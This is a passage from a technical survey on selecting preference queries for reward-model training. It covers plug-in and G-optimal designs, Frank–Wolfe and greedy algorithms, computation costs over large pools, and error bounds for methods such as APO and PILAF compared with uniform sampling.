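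The paper proves that the trace of the plug-in design, evaluated at θ*, is at most C² times the smallest possible trace. C is the product of a bound on how much the matrix I can change between θ₀ and θ* and a similar bound for Σ_D. The bound for I covers all permitted parameters, so C doesn't shrink to 1 even when θ₀ equals θ*. In the eight-response example, C² is again at least 12 million. The theorem shows that using θ₀ instead of θ* increases the trace by at most a finite factor, but it is too loose to estimate the actual increase.

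In practice, the design needs extra labels because of responses that the reference policy rarely gives but the optimal policy would often give. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.46 raises a response's probability from 1% to 50%, although annotators would prefer it in only 61% of comparisons. Suppose prompt B has such a response. Its entry in I(θ*) should be as large as prompt A's, but its plug-in value is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for prompt A. The design again gives prompt B 17% of the labels and needs about 1.8 times as many as the optimal design. A smaller β makes this problem worse because the policy moves further for the same reward.

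### Synthetic tests

Han and colleagues ran two simulations in which the model is exactly right. In both, they compared the design for the true θ*, the plug-in design, uniform sampling over pairs, and a heuristic that draws both responses from the reference policy.

In one simulation, every item has its own parameter and the true rewards vary little. The reference policy is a softmax of Gaussian logits, so some items are much more probable than others. The plug-in design had almost the same small shortfall as the design for the true θ*. Uniform sampling improved with more labels but remained worse than both, and the heuristic did badly and hardly improved. The other simulation uses a linear policy whose features are built from a prompt vector, a response vector and their elementwise product. It measures the shortfall on held-out prompts. The ranking was similar, although uniform sampling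 was worse mainly at small budgets.

The heuristic probably fails because it almost never compares improbable items. Their estimated rewards therefore depend on a few labels, and an item that happens to win its only comparison can take a large share of the trained policy's probability. The square-root rule would give improbable items more labels than sampling in proportion to their frequency would.

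The item simulation is a mild test of the plug-in idea, however. Small rewards keep the optimal policy close to the reference unless β is also small, and they keep every label weight near 0.25. Both of the paper's approximations are then nearly exact. A test with large reward gaps and a small β would have been more informative. (The paper's language-model experiments belong with the other experimental evidence in a later section.)

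### Changing how responses are sampled

Every design described so far chooses queries from a fixed pool. *PILAF* (2025) instead changes the pool by sampling responses differently during DPO training. According to Han and colleagues, it aims to align the gradient of the preference loss with the gradient of the true objective J, so that each training step on the labels also improves the policy.

For a log-linear policy close to the optimum with error Δ, the gradient of the preference loss is about F_DΔ and the gradient of the shortfall is about βI(θ*)Δ. These gradients point the same way for every Δ only if F_D is proportional to I(θ*). Alignment therefore requires information in proportion to how much each direction matters, whereas the trace criterion follows the square-root rule, so it puts relatively more information into directions that matter less. Alignment helps each gradient step,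 while the trace criterion reduces the error left at the end of the labelling budget.

*PILAF* tests its method in two settings, one that collects new labels after each pass over the training data and one that collects them after every step. In both, the method achieved higher reward and a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy than all the baselines. When labels were collected after each pass, it needed over 40% less annotation and computation. A reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the labels in place of people and also measured the final reward. The saving is therefore evidence about learning one fixed scoring function, and human annotators may be noisier and less consistent.

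A developer who must send out one large batch for labeling before training can use the design of Han and colleagues but not PILAF, which needs labels throughout training. A developer with access to annotators during training could in principle combine the two approaches by sampling many responses from the current policy and then choosing which pairs to label.

### If the policy moves away from the target

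Each criterion implies a different assumption about where the reward estimates will matter.

| Criterion | Where the estimates should be accurate |
|---|---|
| G-optimal | On every pair in the pool, however rare |
| Transductive, worst case | On every pair in a list of targets |
| Transductive, average | On pairs drawn from a known distribution |
| Han and colleagues, at θ* | On pairs that the optimal policy would produce |
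| Han and colleagues, plug-in | On pairs that the reference policy produces |
| PILAF | On pairs near the current policy, with new labels as it moves |

A developer who designs for a narrower target gains more if the assumption about the target is right and loses more if it is wrong. In the 100-pair pool, the average design cut the average variance from 2 to 1.2. But if optimisation then moves the policy so that every choice resembles the unusual pair, the relevant variance is 11 under the average design and 2 under the G-optimal design.

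The KL penalty gives limited protection against such a move. It lets the relative probability of two responses change by a factor of exp(gap/β), which is about 22,000 for an estimated reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. Optimisation also favours responses whose reward the model overestimates, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where variance is high. A policy trained hard on a narrowly targeted reward model is therefore likely to drift towards the pairs that the design neglected.

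One precaution is to give half the labels to the targeted design and half to a G-optimal one. V is then at least half of what either design would have produced alone, so no variance is more than double what the better of the two would give. In the 100-pair pool, the increase is smaller. The unusual pair gets 30% of the labels and has a variance of 3.4, and the average variance is 1.4.

Mixing designs helps only with pairs that resemble those in the pool. If the trained policy produces responses that differ in directions the pool doesn't cover, the developer has to sample responses from the new policy and pay for another batch of labels.

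## Computing a design over a large pool

After choosing a criterion, a developer must find the best design over a pool that may hold millions of pairs. Finding the best shares λ is a convex problem because log det V(λ) is concave in the shares, so every local maximum is global. Choosing n pairs is combinatorial because each pair must get a whole number of labels. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* describes such discrete problems as typically NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

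The usual approach is to solve the convex problem and round the result. The convex optimum also gives an upper bound on the determinant achievable with n labels, so comparing a heuristic selection with this bound limits how far the selection can be from the best one.

If each pair can receive only one label, no pair's share of the n labels can exceed 1/n. The problem stays convex, but the best design can be much worse than it would be without this limit. The 100-pair pool from the section on G-optimal designs has 99 pairs along e₁ and one along e₂. With 50 labels, the pair along e₂ gets at most 2% of them, so its variance is at least 50, compared with 2 when annotators can label it repeatedly.

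### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm

The standard method for the convex problem is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which statisticians know as the Fedorov–Wynn algorithm.

1. Start from a design λ whose V(λ) is invertible, such as uniform sampling, and compute V⁻¹.
2. Score every pair in the pool by zᵀV⁻¹z. Let g be the highest score.
3. If g ≤ (1 + ε)d, stop. By the equivalence theorem, the D-efficiency is then at least 1/(1 + ε).
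4. Otherwise set α = (g/d − 1)/(g − 1). Multiply every share by 1 − α, then add α to the share of the highest scorer.
5. Update V⁻¹ and return to step 2.

Moving labels to the highest scorer increases log det V fastest, and α is the best possible step in that direction. This step turns the determinant into

det V · (1 − α)^(d−1) · (1 + α(g − 1)),

and setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the formula in step 4. After the move, the chosen pair's score is exactly d.

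In the 100-pair pool, uniform sampling gives the unusual pair a score of 100 and the other pairs a score of 1.01. With g = 100 and d = 2, the step is (50 − 1)/99 = 0.495. The unusual pair's share becomes 0.505 × 0.01 + 0.495 = 0.5, every score becomes 2, and the algorithm stops after one step. Real pools take more steps because feature differences overlap, so each step also changes the scores of other pairs.

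*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the number of steps that covers this algorithm as a special case. With 100 features and a starting design that is 50% efficient, the bound guarantees a D-efficiency of 99.9% after about 5,900 steps. In the paper's tests with 100 features, about 100 steps were usually enough.

### Multiplicative updates

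Frank–Wolfe scores the whole pool and then raises the share of only one pair. A multiplicative update uses the same scores to change every share at once:

λ_z ← λ_z · zᵀV⁻¹z / d.

The new shares still sum to one because the λ-weighted average score is d. Each update moves labels from pairs that score below d to pairs that score above it, and it never lowers the determinant. In the 100-pair pool, the unusual pair's share goes from 0.01 to 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.5, so this method also finishes in one step.

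The multiplicative update is slow to remove pairs that are almost good enough. A pair whose score stays at 0.99d loses 1% of its share per round, so the share takes 229 rounds to shrink tenfold. A share of zero stays at zero, so the starting design must include every pair that might matter.

### Rounding shares to whole labels

An optimal design can assign a pair a fractional number of labels, such as 3.4. Scheid and colleagues round each label count nλ_z up to an integer, which preserves the guarantee on g but can exceed the budget by up to one label for each pair with a positive share. They require n ≥ d², and there is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d+1)/2 pairs, so with that design the overrun is at most about half the budget.

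The starting design can make the overrun far worse. ODPO starts Frank–Wolfe from uniform sampling, and each step multiplies the old shares by 1 − α, so no share reaches zero. If the developer follows the pseudocode literally, rounding up gives every pair at least one label. Starting from about d pairs avoids this, because each step then adds at most one new pair.

To stay within a budget of n labels, a developer whose design uses m pairs can give each pair (n − m)λ_z labels, rounded up. The total is then at most n, and the D-efficiency relative to the unrounded design is at least 1 − m/n. For n = 10,000 and d = 10, rounding an optimal design with 55 pairs loses at most 0.55% of the efficiency. For d = 100, an optimal design may use 5,050 pairs, and the guaranteed efficiency falls to 49.5%. For d = 768, m can exceed n, in which case there is no guarantee.

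Thekumparampil and colleagues instead draw queries at random from the design in their theory and simulations. This is simple but wastes labels when the budget is small. If d pairs each have a share of 1/d, then d random draws miss about 37% of them, whereas labeling each pair once would cover all d directions.

### Fewer labels than features

When n is below d, every selection has a determinant of zero, so the D-criterion can't rank them, and the scores don't exist because the matrix has no inverse. The remedy is again to add a small multiple of the identity, called a ridge:

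det(κI + Σ z zᵀ) = κ^(d−n) · det(κI + G),

where G is the n × n matrix of inner products between the selected feature differences. Only G depends on the choice of pairs.

The size of κ affects which pairs are selected. As κ approaches zero, the criterion becomes the volume spanned by the selected differences, which favours long vectors at right angles. When κ is large, the criterion approaches the sum of their squared lengths, which favours the longest differences even if they are nearly parallel. Thekumparampil and colleagues use a ridge of 10⁻⁶ in their tests on real rankings, mainly to keep the inverse stable. Shen and colleagues set the ridge from the prior variance of the reward weights, which gives it a clearer meaning.

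A ridge also changes the stopping rule. If Frank–Wolfe uses A = V(λ) + κ′I, the highest score at the optimum is tr(VA⁻¹), which is less than d. If all feature differences have length at most 1 and κ′ = 1/d, no score can exceed d under any design, so a test that compares the highest score g with d stops the algorithm before its first step. The routine in Scheid and colleagues' appendix takes a ridge as input but still tests against d. For n labels and a total ridge of κ, κ′ should be κ/n.

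### Greedy selection

The greedy determinant rule from the section on D-optimal designs solves the combinatorial problem directly. Without the label weights, it starts from A = κI and keeps adding the pair with the highest score zᵀA⁻¹z until the budget runs out. Recomputing the inverse each time would take on the order of d³ multiplications. The Sherman–Morrison formula needs only about d²:

(A + z zᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − u uᵀ/(1 + s), where u = A⁻¹z and s = z·u.

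By the same formula, the score of any other pair x falls by (x·u)²/(1 + s), so updating it takes one inner product of length d instead of a new quadratic form with d² terms.

Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in log det A. This holds because log det A is submodular, meaning that a pair adds less the more pairs the selection already contains. Adding pair z increases log det A by log(1 + zᵀA⁻¹z), and zᵀA⁻¹z can only fall as A grows. At any point, adding all n pairs of the best selection would close the remaining gap to that selection's log det A, so at least one of them alone must close at least 1/n of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after n picks at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≤ 1/e of the original gap remains.

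The 63% applies to a logarithm, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the best selection raises the geometric mean of A's eigenvalues from κ to 1,000κ. Greedy selection is then guaranteed to reach only 1,000^0.632 ≈ 79 times κ, a D-efficiency of 8%. A smaller ridge weakens the guarantee further. Comparing the greedy determinant with the convex optimum usually gives a more useful bound.

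Submodularity also saves time without changing the result. Since scores only fall as the design grows, an old score is an upper limit on the current one. The developer can sort the pairs by their old scores and rescore from the top, stopping once the best new score is higher than every remaining old score.

### What a realistic pool costs

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts with 8 responses each. Each prompt gives 28 pairs, so the pool holds 2.8 million pairs. With d = 4,096 features, computing the quadratic form zᵀV⁻¹z for one pair takes about 17 million multiplications, so scoring the whole pool takes about 5 × 10¹³. A processor that does 10¹³ multiplications per second needs about five seconds. Picking 10,000 pairs and rescoring the whole pool for each one would take about 13 hours.

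Updating the old scores avoids nearly all of this work. The inner product x·u is the difference between two responses' inner products with u, so each update needs only 800,000 inner products of length-4,096 vectors, or 3.3 × 10⁹ multiplications. All 10,000 picks take less computation than one full pass. The bottleneck becomes memory bandwidth, because every pick reads about 13 gigabytes of features. At a terabyte per second, the reads for all the picks take about two minutes. Frank–Wolfe can update its scores the same way after its first pass.

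| Method | Multiplications per pass | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full scoring | 4.7 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
| Updating old scores | 3.3 × 10⁹ | A little numerical accuracy |
| Subsampling 20,000 pairs | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | Rare kinds of pair |
| Projecting to 100 features | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | Differences outside the projection |
| Subsampling and projecting | 2 × 10⁸ | Both |

Projection also makes the design problem statistically easier, since there are fewer directions to cover. But principal component analysis (PCA), the usual method, keeps the directions in which responses vary most, and annotators may care about the discarded ones, which the design is not chosen to cover. In one test, Thekumparampil and colleagues reduced 1,024 features to 98 by PCA, which lost very little because their 100 answers to one question could differ in at most 99 directions. The same reduction would lose much more on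 a pool with 100,000 prompts. In their simulations, they compressed 384 features to 10 with UMAP, a non-linear method, so a reward that was linear in the original features need not be linear in the new ones.

Subsampling tends to miss rare pairs, which are often the most valuable ones for a design. Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts at random in each round and select from 20,000 candidate pairs. If a kind of pair occurs 28 times in the pool of 2.8 million, a random sample of 20,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none of that kind. The developer can check for this at the end with one pass over the whole pool, which gives the efficiency bound d/g for that pool. If the bound is too low, the developer can add the highest-scoring pairs to the sample and solve again.

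Batching reduces the number of passes by taking several top-scoring pairs before updating the scores. The resulting loss depends on how many labels have already been collected. After a pair with score s is labeled, an exact duplicate's score drops to s/(1 + s). If s = 0.1, the duplicate still scores 0.09 and picking it does little harm, but if s = 100, it scores only 0.99 and picking it wastes almost the whole label. Scores are high early on, when there are fewer labels than features, so batches should start small and grow.

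### The gradient shortcut

Shen and colleagues avoid repeated passes. They give each candidate pair a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 for pairs in the batch and 0 for the rest, and write the determinant of the batch's information matrix as a function of these weights. They treat the weights as continuous and approximate the function linearly around the point where every weight is 1. The slope with respect to each pair's weight is proportional to σ′(z·θ̂)·zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information from all candidates together. They select the pairs with the largest slopes as the batch.

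This shortcut needs only one pass, but it ignores overlap between the chosen pairs. Suppose the label weights are equal, 90 candidate pairs point along e₁, 10 point along e₂, and the budget is 10. The scores are 1.1 for the common pairs and 10 for the rare ones. Taking the highest scores selects all ten rare pairs and gives no information about e₁, so the determinant is zero. The best choice is five of each. The linear approximation is accurate only near the point where all selection weights are 1, but choosing 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 sets at least 95% of those weights to 0.

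Adding the information from earlier rounds to M, as in their past-aware variant, corrects this only slowly. If each round has a fresh pool with the same mix, the first eight batches contain only e₂.

Shen and colleagues also mention drawing pairs at random in proportion to their slopes, which works much better here. The 90 common pairs and the 10 rare ones have the same total slope, so each direction gets about half the labels. This is equivalent to sampling from the design that one multiplicative update produces from uniform sampling. (D-optimal selection still did well in Shen and colleagues' benchmark, which a later section covers.)

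### Randomised Frank–Wolfe for very large sets of lists

Thekumparampil and colleagues consider annotators who rank K items at a time. A question with 100 answers has 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 lists of three, and about 17 trillion lists of ten. Scoring every list of ten even once is impractical.

Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, changes Frank–Wolfe in four ways.

- **Cached scores:** a list's score is the sum of its pairs' scores. The algorithm computes the 4,950 pair scores once per step, after which scoring a list takes only additions.
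- **Random candidates:** each step scores R randomly chosen lists and moves weight to the best of them.
- **Small matrices:** a list of K items adds K(K − 1)/2 feature differences to V at once. A matrix version of the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse using a matrix of that size. The best step no longer has a simple formula, so the algorithm searches for it numerically, which takes 76 cheap evaluations.
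- **Sparse storage:** the algorithm stores only the lists with positive shares, and each step adds at most one.

The convergence theorem does not prove that random candidates save work. When the algorithm scores one list in a thousand, the bound on the number of steps grows at least a thousandfold, so the bound on the total number of scored lists doesn't fall. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the single best list. This is too pessimistic, because a random sample of 100,000 lists has a 95% chance of containing one from the top 0.003%, and such a list is usually nearly as good as the best.

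In tests with R of up to 100,000, the algorithm converged in 200 steps on one dataset and 1,500 on another. For lists of ten, the algorithm examines fewer than one in 100,000 possible lists in 1,500 steps. Convergence means that the objective stopped improving, so the algorithm could still have missed a rare but valuable list.

For lists of three with 100 features, 1,000 steps took 1,647 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and the 100 steps that were usually enough took 165 seconds. The paper compares this with 4,927 seconds for DBSCAN, a clustering method, but that is the total for runs at six settings, the fastest of which took 37 seconds. Scoring 4,950 pairs takes only about 50 million multiplications, so most of the 1.6 seconds per step is probably overhead that better code could remove.

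With simulated rankings on three question-answering datasets, DopeWolfe ordered answers more accurately than uniform sampling and two clustering baselines. The paper reports that on Nectar it needed about a tenth as many samples. With real rankings on two of the datasets, it beat uniform sampling at every list length tested. But those real rankings are fixed and noise-free, so the test measures how well the chosen lists cover the answers, not how well the design works when annotators disagree.

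### Designing queries from a generative model

All these algorithms choose from responses that already exist. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* instead optimises how queries are generated. Its method, ED-PBRL, learns a user's taste in images. Four policies each build a prompt from six phrases. After each phrase, an image model renders the four prompts and the user picks a favourite image.

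There are too many possible prompts to list, so the design variables are how often each policy uses each phrase at each step. The number of variables grows with the size of the vocabulary, not the number of prompts. The paper also replaces the unknown choice probabilities with 1/K for K policies, which for pairs means using V/4 in place of M.

The resulting information matrix has two parts: the covariance of the features within each policy, averaged over policies, and the covariance between the policies' mean features. If the policies choose phrases independently, the exact expectation under equal choice probabilities multiplies the first part by 1 − 1/K. Leaving out this factor makes the objective concave, which the exact version generally isn't. With four policies (K = 4), the omission overstates the information by at most a third, which is acceptable because the concave problem's global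 optimum can be found.

Frank–Wolfe again solves the problem, but it can't score every prompt, so each step uses reinforcement learning. The gradient of the objective gives the reward for each phrase, and reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest total reward. The algorithm then mixes this policy into the current one. If each step is solved exactly, the error after k steps is of order 1/k. For a vocabulary of about 5,000 phrases, the optimisation takes around 10 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. This approach also works for average transductive criteria, such as the one used in the main experiments, whereas the greedy guarantee relies on the submodularity of the D-criterion.

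In simulations with a known linear reward, ED-PBRL recovered the weights more accurately than random queries did. Another test used the language model GPT-4.1-mini in place of the user. After 50 rounds of six choices, the fitted model predicted 60.4% of held-out choices with designed queries and 51.1% with random ones, against 25% for guessing. Random queries did better for three of the ten styles, and the average advantage across styles is less than two standard errors from zero. Each method also appears to have been tested on its own held-out queries, and designed queries show more varied images, which may make the choices easier to predict.

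A variant drops the fixed vocabulary and uses four GPT-2 language models as policies. It trains them with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, to increase the log det of the information matrix. The objective rose steadily over 200 iterations, and the models learned to write clearly different kinds of prompt. However, the problem is no longer convex, so reaching a global optimum is no longer guaranteed.

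## How much designs improve error bounds over uniform sampling

Uniform sampling needs no computation, so a design is worth computing only if it saves enough labels. The saving is easiest to calculate in the linear approximation, which ignores the label weights and treats the variance of a pair's estimated reward gap as proportional to zᵀV⁻¹z/n. A sampling method with three times the variance at the same n therefore needs three times as many labels for the same precision. Liu and colleagues warn that design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these are for deep networks.

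### Worst-case error

Let V_U be the covariance matrix under uniform sampling and g_U the largest value of zᵀV_U⁻¹z in the pool. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a G-optimal design lowers this maximum to d. Uniform sampling therefore needs g_U/d times as many labels to match the design's worst-case precision.

On the 100-pair pool this ratio is 100/2, a 50-fold saving. Each pair contributes z zᵀ/N to V_U, so its variance can't exceed N, and it equals N when the pair differs in a direction that no other pair covers. The largest possible saving is therefore N/d, which grows with the pool without limit.

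These formulas assume that uniform sampling spreads its labels evenly, but random draws may not do so. Fifty draws from the 100-pair pool miss the unusual pair 61% of the time, which leaves its reward gap unknown. *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification* (2017) proves that on the order of K log d + K/ε random draws are enough for least squares to reduce its excess error to a fraction ε of the best linear fit's error, where K is a condition number of the sampling distribution. For uniform sampling K equals g_U, and the paper constructs a distribution with K = d for any pool. *Active Regression by Stratification* (2014) describes a method for randomly drawn data, and its guarantee likewise holds only once the number of labels exceeds a condition number times logarithmic factors.

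One distribution with K = d draws each pair with probability proportional to its leverage score, zᵀV_U⁻¹z. Applying one multiplicative update to uniform sampling produces the same design. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* (2023) reports that it needs on the order of d log d + d/ε labels, even if the labels don't follow a linear model. The fit must then weight each label by the pair's probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the design. Otherwise, when the reward is not linear, the fit favours the pairs that the design oversampled.

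### Average error over the pool

A developer may care more about typical pairs than about the worst one. The average variance over the pool is tr(V_U V(λ)⁻¹). Under uniform sampling, this is the trace of the identity matrix, which is d however lopsided the pool is. A G-optimal design's average variance is never higher than d but isn't always lower, and on the 100-pair pool it equals d.

A design that minimises the average can do better, up to a limit. Suppose all feature differences have length 1, so that V(λ) has trace 1 under any design. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

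tr(V_U V(λ)⁻¹) ≥ (√μ₁ + … + √μ_d)²,

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of V_U. These add up to 1, so the right-hand side is at least 1 and no design can save more than a factor of d. On the 100-pair pool the right-hand side is (√0.99 + √0.01)² ≈ 1.2, which the best design attains, for a saving of about 1.67.

How much a design can save depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. If they are all equal, the right-hand side is d and a design can save nothing. With d = 768, a design can save at most a factor of 1.9 if the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, and at most a factor of 24 if it is proportional to 1/i². When the differences vary in length, a design can also favour long ones, which multiplies the limit of d by the ratio of the largest squared length to the average squared length.

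*Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) gives a pool that comes within a factor of four of that limit. One direction makes up nearly the whole pool, and each of the other d − 1 directions makes up 1/d² of it. Uniform sampling has an average variance of d/n. Giving about half the labels to the common direction and splitting the rest evenly among the others lowers it to at most 4/n. For d = 768 this is a 192-fold reduction, but reductions that large require an extreme pool, and in this one each rare direction appears in only one pair in 590,000.

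Chaudhuri and colleagues also cover logistic labels. They show that, for large n, the maximum likelihood estimate's average excess log-loss over the pool is proportional to tr(M(λ, θ*)⁻¹M_U)/n, where M_U is the information matrix under uniform sampling. The trace is again d under uniform sampling, whatever θ* is. The best design depends on θ*, so their method has two stages.

1. Label a random pilot batch and fit a first estimate of θ.
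2. Find the design that minimises the trace at that estimate, and draw the remaining n labels from a mixture of this design and uniform sampling. The uniform part has a share of n^(−1/6), or 22% for n = 10,000.

They prove that this achieves the best possible rate, including the constant, so more than one round of adaptation brings no further gain in the limit. The pilot can be expensive, though. (For logistic regression with well-conditioned features of bounded length, the paper claims that a pilot somewhat larger than order d is enough. But its theorem requires at least order tr(M_U⁻¹), which is d² here because every eigenvalue of M_U is of order 1/d.)

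### A pool on which uniform sampling fails

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that sampling prompts uniformly can leave a large suboptimality gap. This gap is the worst-prompt loss that Scheid and colleagues call simple regret.

Their pool has N prompts with two responses each, and the feature vectors are two-dimensional. The feature difference is (1, 0) on N − 1 prompts and (−1/2, √3/2), which points 120 degrees away, on the remaining one. The true θ* has length α and lies halfway between these directions, so the better response has a reward α/2 higher on every prompt.

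Suppose all n random draws miss the rare prompt and the better response wins every comparison. The likelihood then depends only on the first weight and increases with it, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of length at most α is (α, 0). On the rare prompt, this estimate gives a reward gap of −α/2, so the model picks the worse response and the loss is α/2.

To make this outcome likely, Das and colleagues set α = 2·log(N − 1). The better response then wins each comparison with probability 1 − 1/N, and each draw misses the rare prompt with the same probability. The probability that all n draws miss the rare prompt and the better response wins every comparison is (1 − 1/N)^(2n), which is at least 1 − 2n/N. With N = 1,000 and n = 50, the loss on the rare prompt is 6.9 with probability at least 0.9, but the loss averaged over all prompts is about 0.007.

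How much this result matters in practice depends on its premises.

The construction requires a direction that only one prompt in the pool covers. The worst-case saving then reaches its maximum, N/d = 500. Any design based on the features would select this rare prompt almost immediately. Even uniform sampling would select it quickly if duplicate feature differences were removed first, because only two pairs would remain.

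For a fixed pool, the error of uniform sampling goes to zero as labels accumulate. With N = 1,000, the chance of missing the rare prompt is 95% after 50 draws, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. The theorem describes pools much larger than the label budget, which is the usual situation in reward modelling. In such pools, the error of uniform sampling depends on how many prompts share the rare direction. With 10,000 labels, uniform sampling has a 95% chance of including at least one pair of any given kind that makes up 0.03% of the pool, or about 200 pairs out of 660,000, although a single label may still be wrong.

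**A reward norm that grows with the pool.** At N = 1,000 the length of θ* is 13.8, and annotators pick the better response 99.9% of the time. The failure also occurs without this premise, which looks like the most artificial one. Suppose α = 2, so the better response wins only 73% of comparisons, and θ̂ is estimated with a small penalty on its length. If 50 draws miss the rare prompt, the estimate puts zero weight on the second feature and almost certainly a positive weight on the first. The model then picks the worse response on the rare prompt again and loses a reward of 1. The overall probability of this loss is about 0.95.

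The suboptimality gap measures only the loss on the worst prompt, so a loss on one prompt in a thousand counts as much as the same loss on all of them. Zhao and Jun criticise the measure for this and for ignoring the order of responses below the best. A model that identifies the best of three responses has a gap of zero even if it can't rank the other two. The measure suits a developer who can't tolerate a bad answer to any prompt, but 0.007 is negligible for one who wants good answers on average.

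### APO's selection rule and its guarantee

Das and colleagues propose APO, a sequential method that labels one pair at a time.

1. Fit θ̂ to the labels so far, with a limit B on its length.
2. Compute H, the total information at θ̂ from all past pairs plus a small ridge.
3. Over all prompts and all pairs of responses to them, pick the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, and label it.
4. After n labels, average the estimates from all rounds and choose the response with the highest estimated reward on each prompt.

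The rule picks the pair whose reward gap is least certain. It is the greedy determinant rule without the weight on the candidate pair's own label, so it can choose comparisons with predictable outcomes.

All differences in the pool above have length 1, so the rule's first choice is arbitrary. Its second choice is the direction not yet labelled, so the rare prompt gets a label by the second round. If both labels favour the better response, the maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly θ*.

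The guarantee uses κ, which here denotes the logistic curvature constant and no longer a ridge. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(z·θ) over all pairs and all permitted θ. For features of length at most 1, κ can be as large as e^(2B) + 2 + e^(−2B), which is the 1/γ of the fixed-design bound. Das and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is at most

C · √( B³ · [d log(Bn/d) + log(n/δ)] · log(1 + n/(ρκd)) · κd/n ),

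where ρ is the ridge and C an unspecified constant. Ignoring logarithms, this is of order d·√(κB³/n).

The proof bounds the regret on each prompt by the parameter error multiplied by the uncertainty of one pair, as in the analysis of ODPO. APO labels the most uncertain pair in each round, so this uncertainty is at most that of the labelled pair. Replacing H by the covariance matrix introduces a factor of √κ. Labelling a pair with score s multiplies the determinant of the covariance matrix by 1 + s. Because the features have bounded length, the determinant grows at most about as fast as nᵈ, so the scores over n rounds add up to at most order d log n. The average score is therefore at most of order d log n/n, close to the d/n of a G-optimal design, and APO achieves this without computing a design in advance.

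APO's bound does not depend on g_U, so a lopsided pool does not weaken it. But on the pool the paper uses for its lower bound, κ grows with N and reaches about a million at N = 1,000. With C = 1 and the logarithms dropped, APO's bound falls below 6.9 only after about 220 million labels. By then, uniform sampling would have labelled the rare prompt about 220,000 times. The two theorems therefore don't show an advantage for APO at any one budget. The version with α = 2 gives a better comparison because κ stays at 9.5 however large the pool is. APO's bound then shrinks as n grows, while uniform sampling still misses the rare prompt in any pool much larger than n.

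An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues has a bound proportional to κ instead of √κ. It picks one response adaptively and the other at random, which Das and colleagues consider wasteful because the random response will usually lose. The improvement from κ to √κ grows exponentially with B, from a factor of 3 at B = 1 to 20 at B = 3.

The remaining √κ seems too pessimistic for large n, because simple regret counts only wrong choices. Das and colleagues believe the factor is unavoidable because their target is the reward itself, not the win probability, which is reasonable if every reward gap has to be estimated accurately. A weighted D-optimal design at θ* keeps the variance of each estimated gap at or below d/(σ′(z·θ*)·n). This variance may be large for lopsided pairs, but the model chooses the wrong response only if the error exceeds the true gap, which is also large. With enough labels,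 only near-ties remain in doubt. For these, σ′(z·θ*) is about 0.25, so the variance is at most about 4d/n, whatever κ is.

The practical version of APO replaces H with the unweighted covariance matrix, which takes less computation to update, and labels the most uncertain pairs in batches. According to Das and colleagues, the theoretical result still holds with this matrix.

### The error that no design can remove

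APO and ODPO both have error bounds of order d/√n when rewards are bounded. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. For d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d², and for any way of choosing pairs and responses, there is a pool and a θ* for which the expected simple regret is at least

(e⁻⁵/4) · d/√n ≈ 0.0017 · d/√n.

In the proof, the responses are the corners of a cube, with every feature equal to ±1/√d, and every weight in θ* is ±√(d/n). The best response matches the sign of every weight. Flipping the sign of one weight changes the reward gap between any two responses by at most 4/√n, so one label gives information of order 1/n about that sign. After n labels, there is still a constant probability of getting each sign wrong. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by at least 1/√n, so the expected loss over all d signs is at least of order d/√n.

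(The printed proof assumes that reward gaps are at most 1/2, which in this pool requires n ≥ 16d². A standard inequality for the divergence between two logistic labels repairs the step and improves e⁻⁵ to e⁻².)

Scheid and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds on expected regret as matching up to constant and logarithmic factors. With d = 768 and n = d², those factors make the upper bound about 50,000 times the lower one. The theorems establish how regret scales with d and n but can't be used to predict its size.

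Uniform sampling is close to optimal on the pool used to prove the lower bound. The covariance matrix of uniformly drawn corner pairs is a multiple of the identity. The best design compares only opposite corners and needs half as many labels as uniform sampling, because two random corners agree on about half their coordinates.

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind ODPO's upper bound gives regret of order √(d·g_U/n) under uniform sampling, once the draws cover the pool, and √(d·d/n) under a G-optimal design. The design replaces g_U, which depends on how lopsided the pool is, with its smallest possible value, d. The other factor of d comes from estimating d unknown weights and remains under every design.

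These results assume n ≥ d². The lower bound needs this because the θ* in its proof has length d/√n, which must not exceed 1. The upper bound needs only about half as many labels, because an optimal design can use up to d(d+1)/2 pairs.

| Features d | Labels required, d² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 768 | 590,000 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million |

A dataset with 100,000 labels satisfies the condition only up to d = 316. At that point, reducing the number of features helps more than better query selection can. Halving d lowers a bound of order d/√n as much as quadrupling the number of labels, provided the remaining features still predict the reward.

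Zhao and Jun point out that all these guarantees are for the worst-case pool and θ*. Bounds that depend on the actual reward gaps can be much smaller, and the section on near-ties discusses them.

### When uniform sampling is already near-optimal

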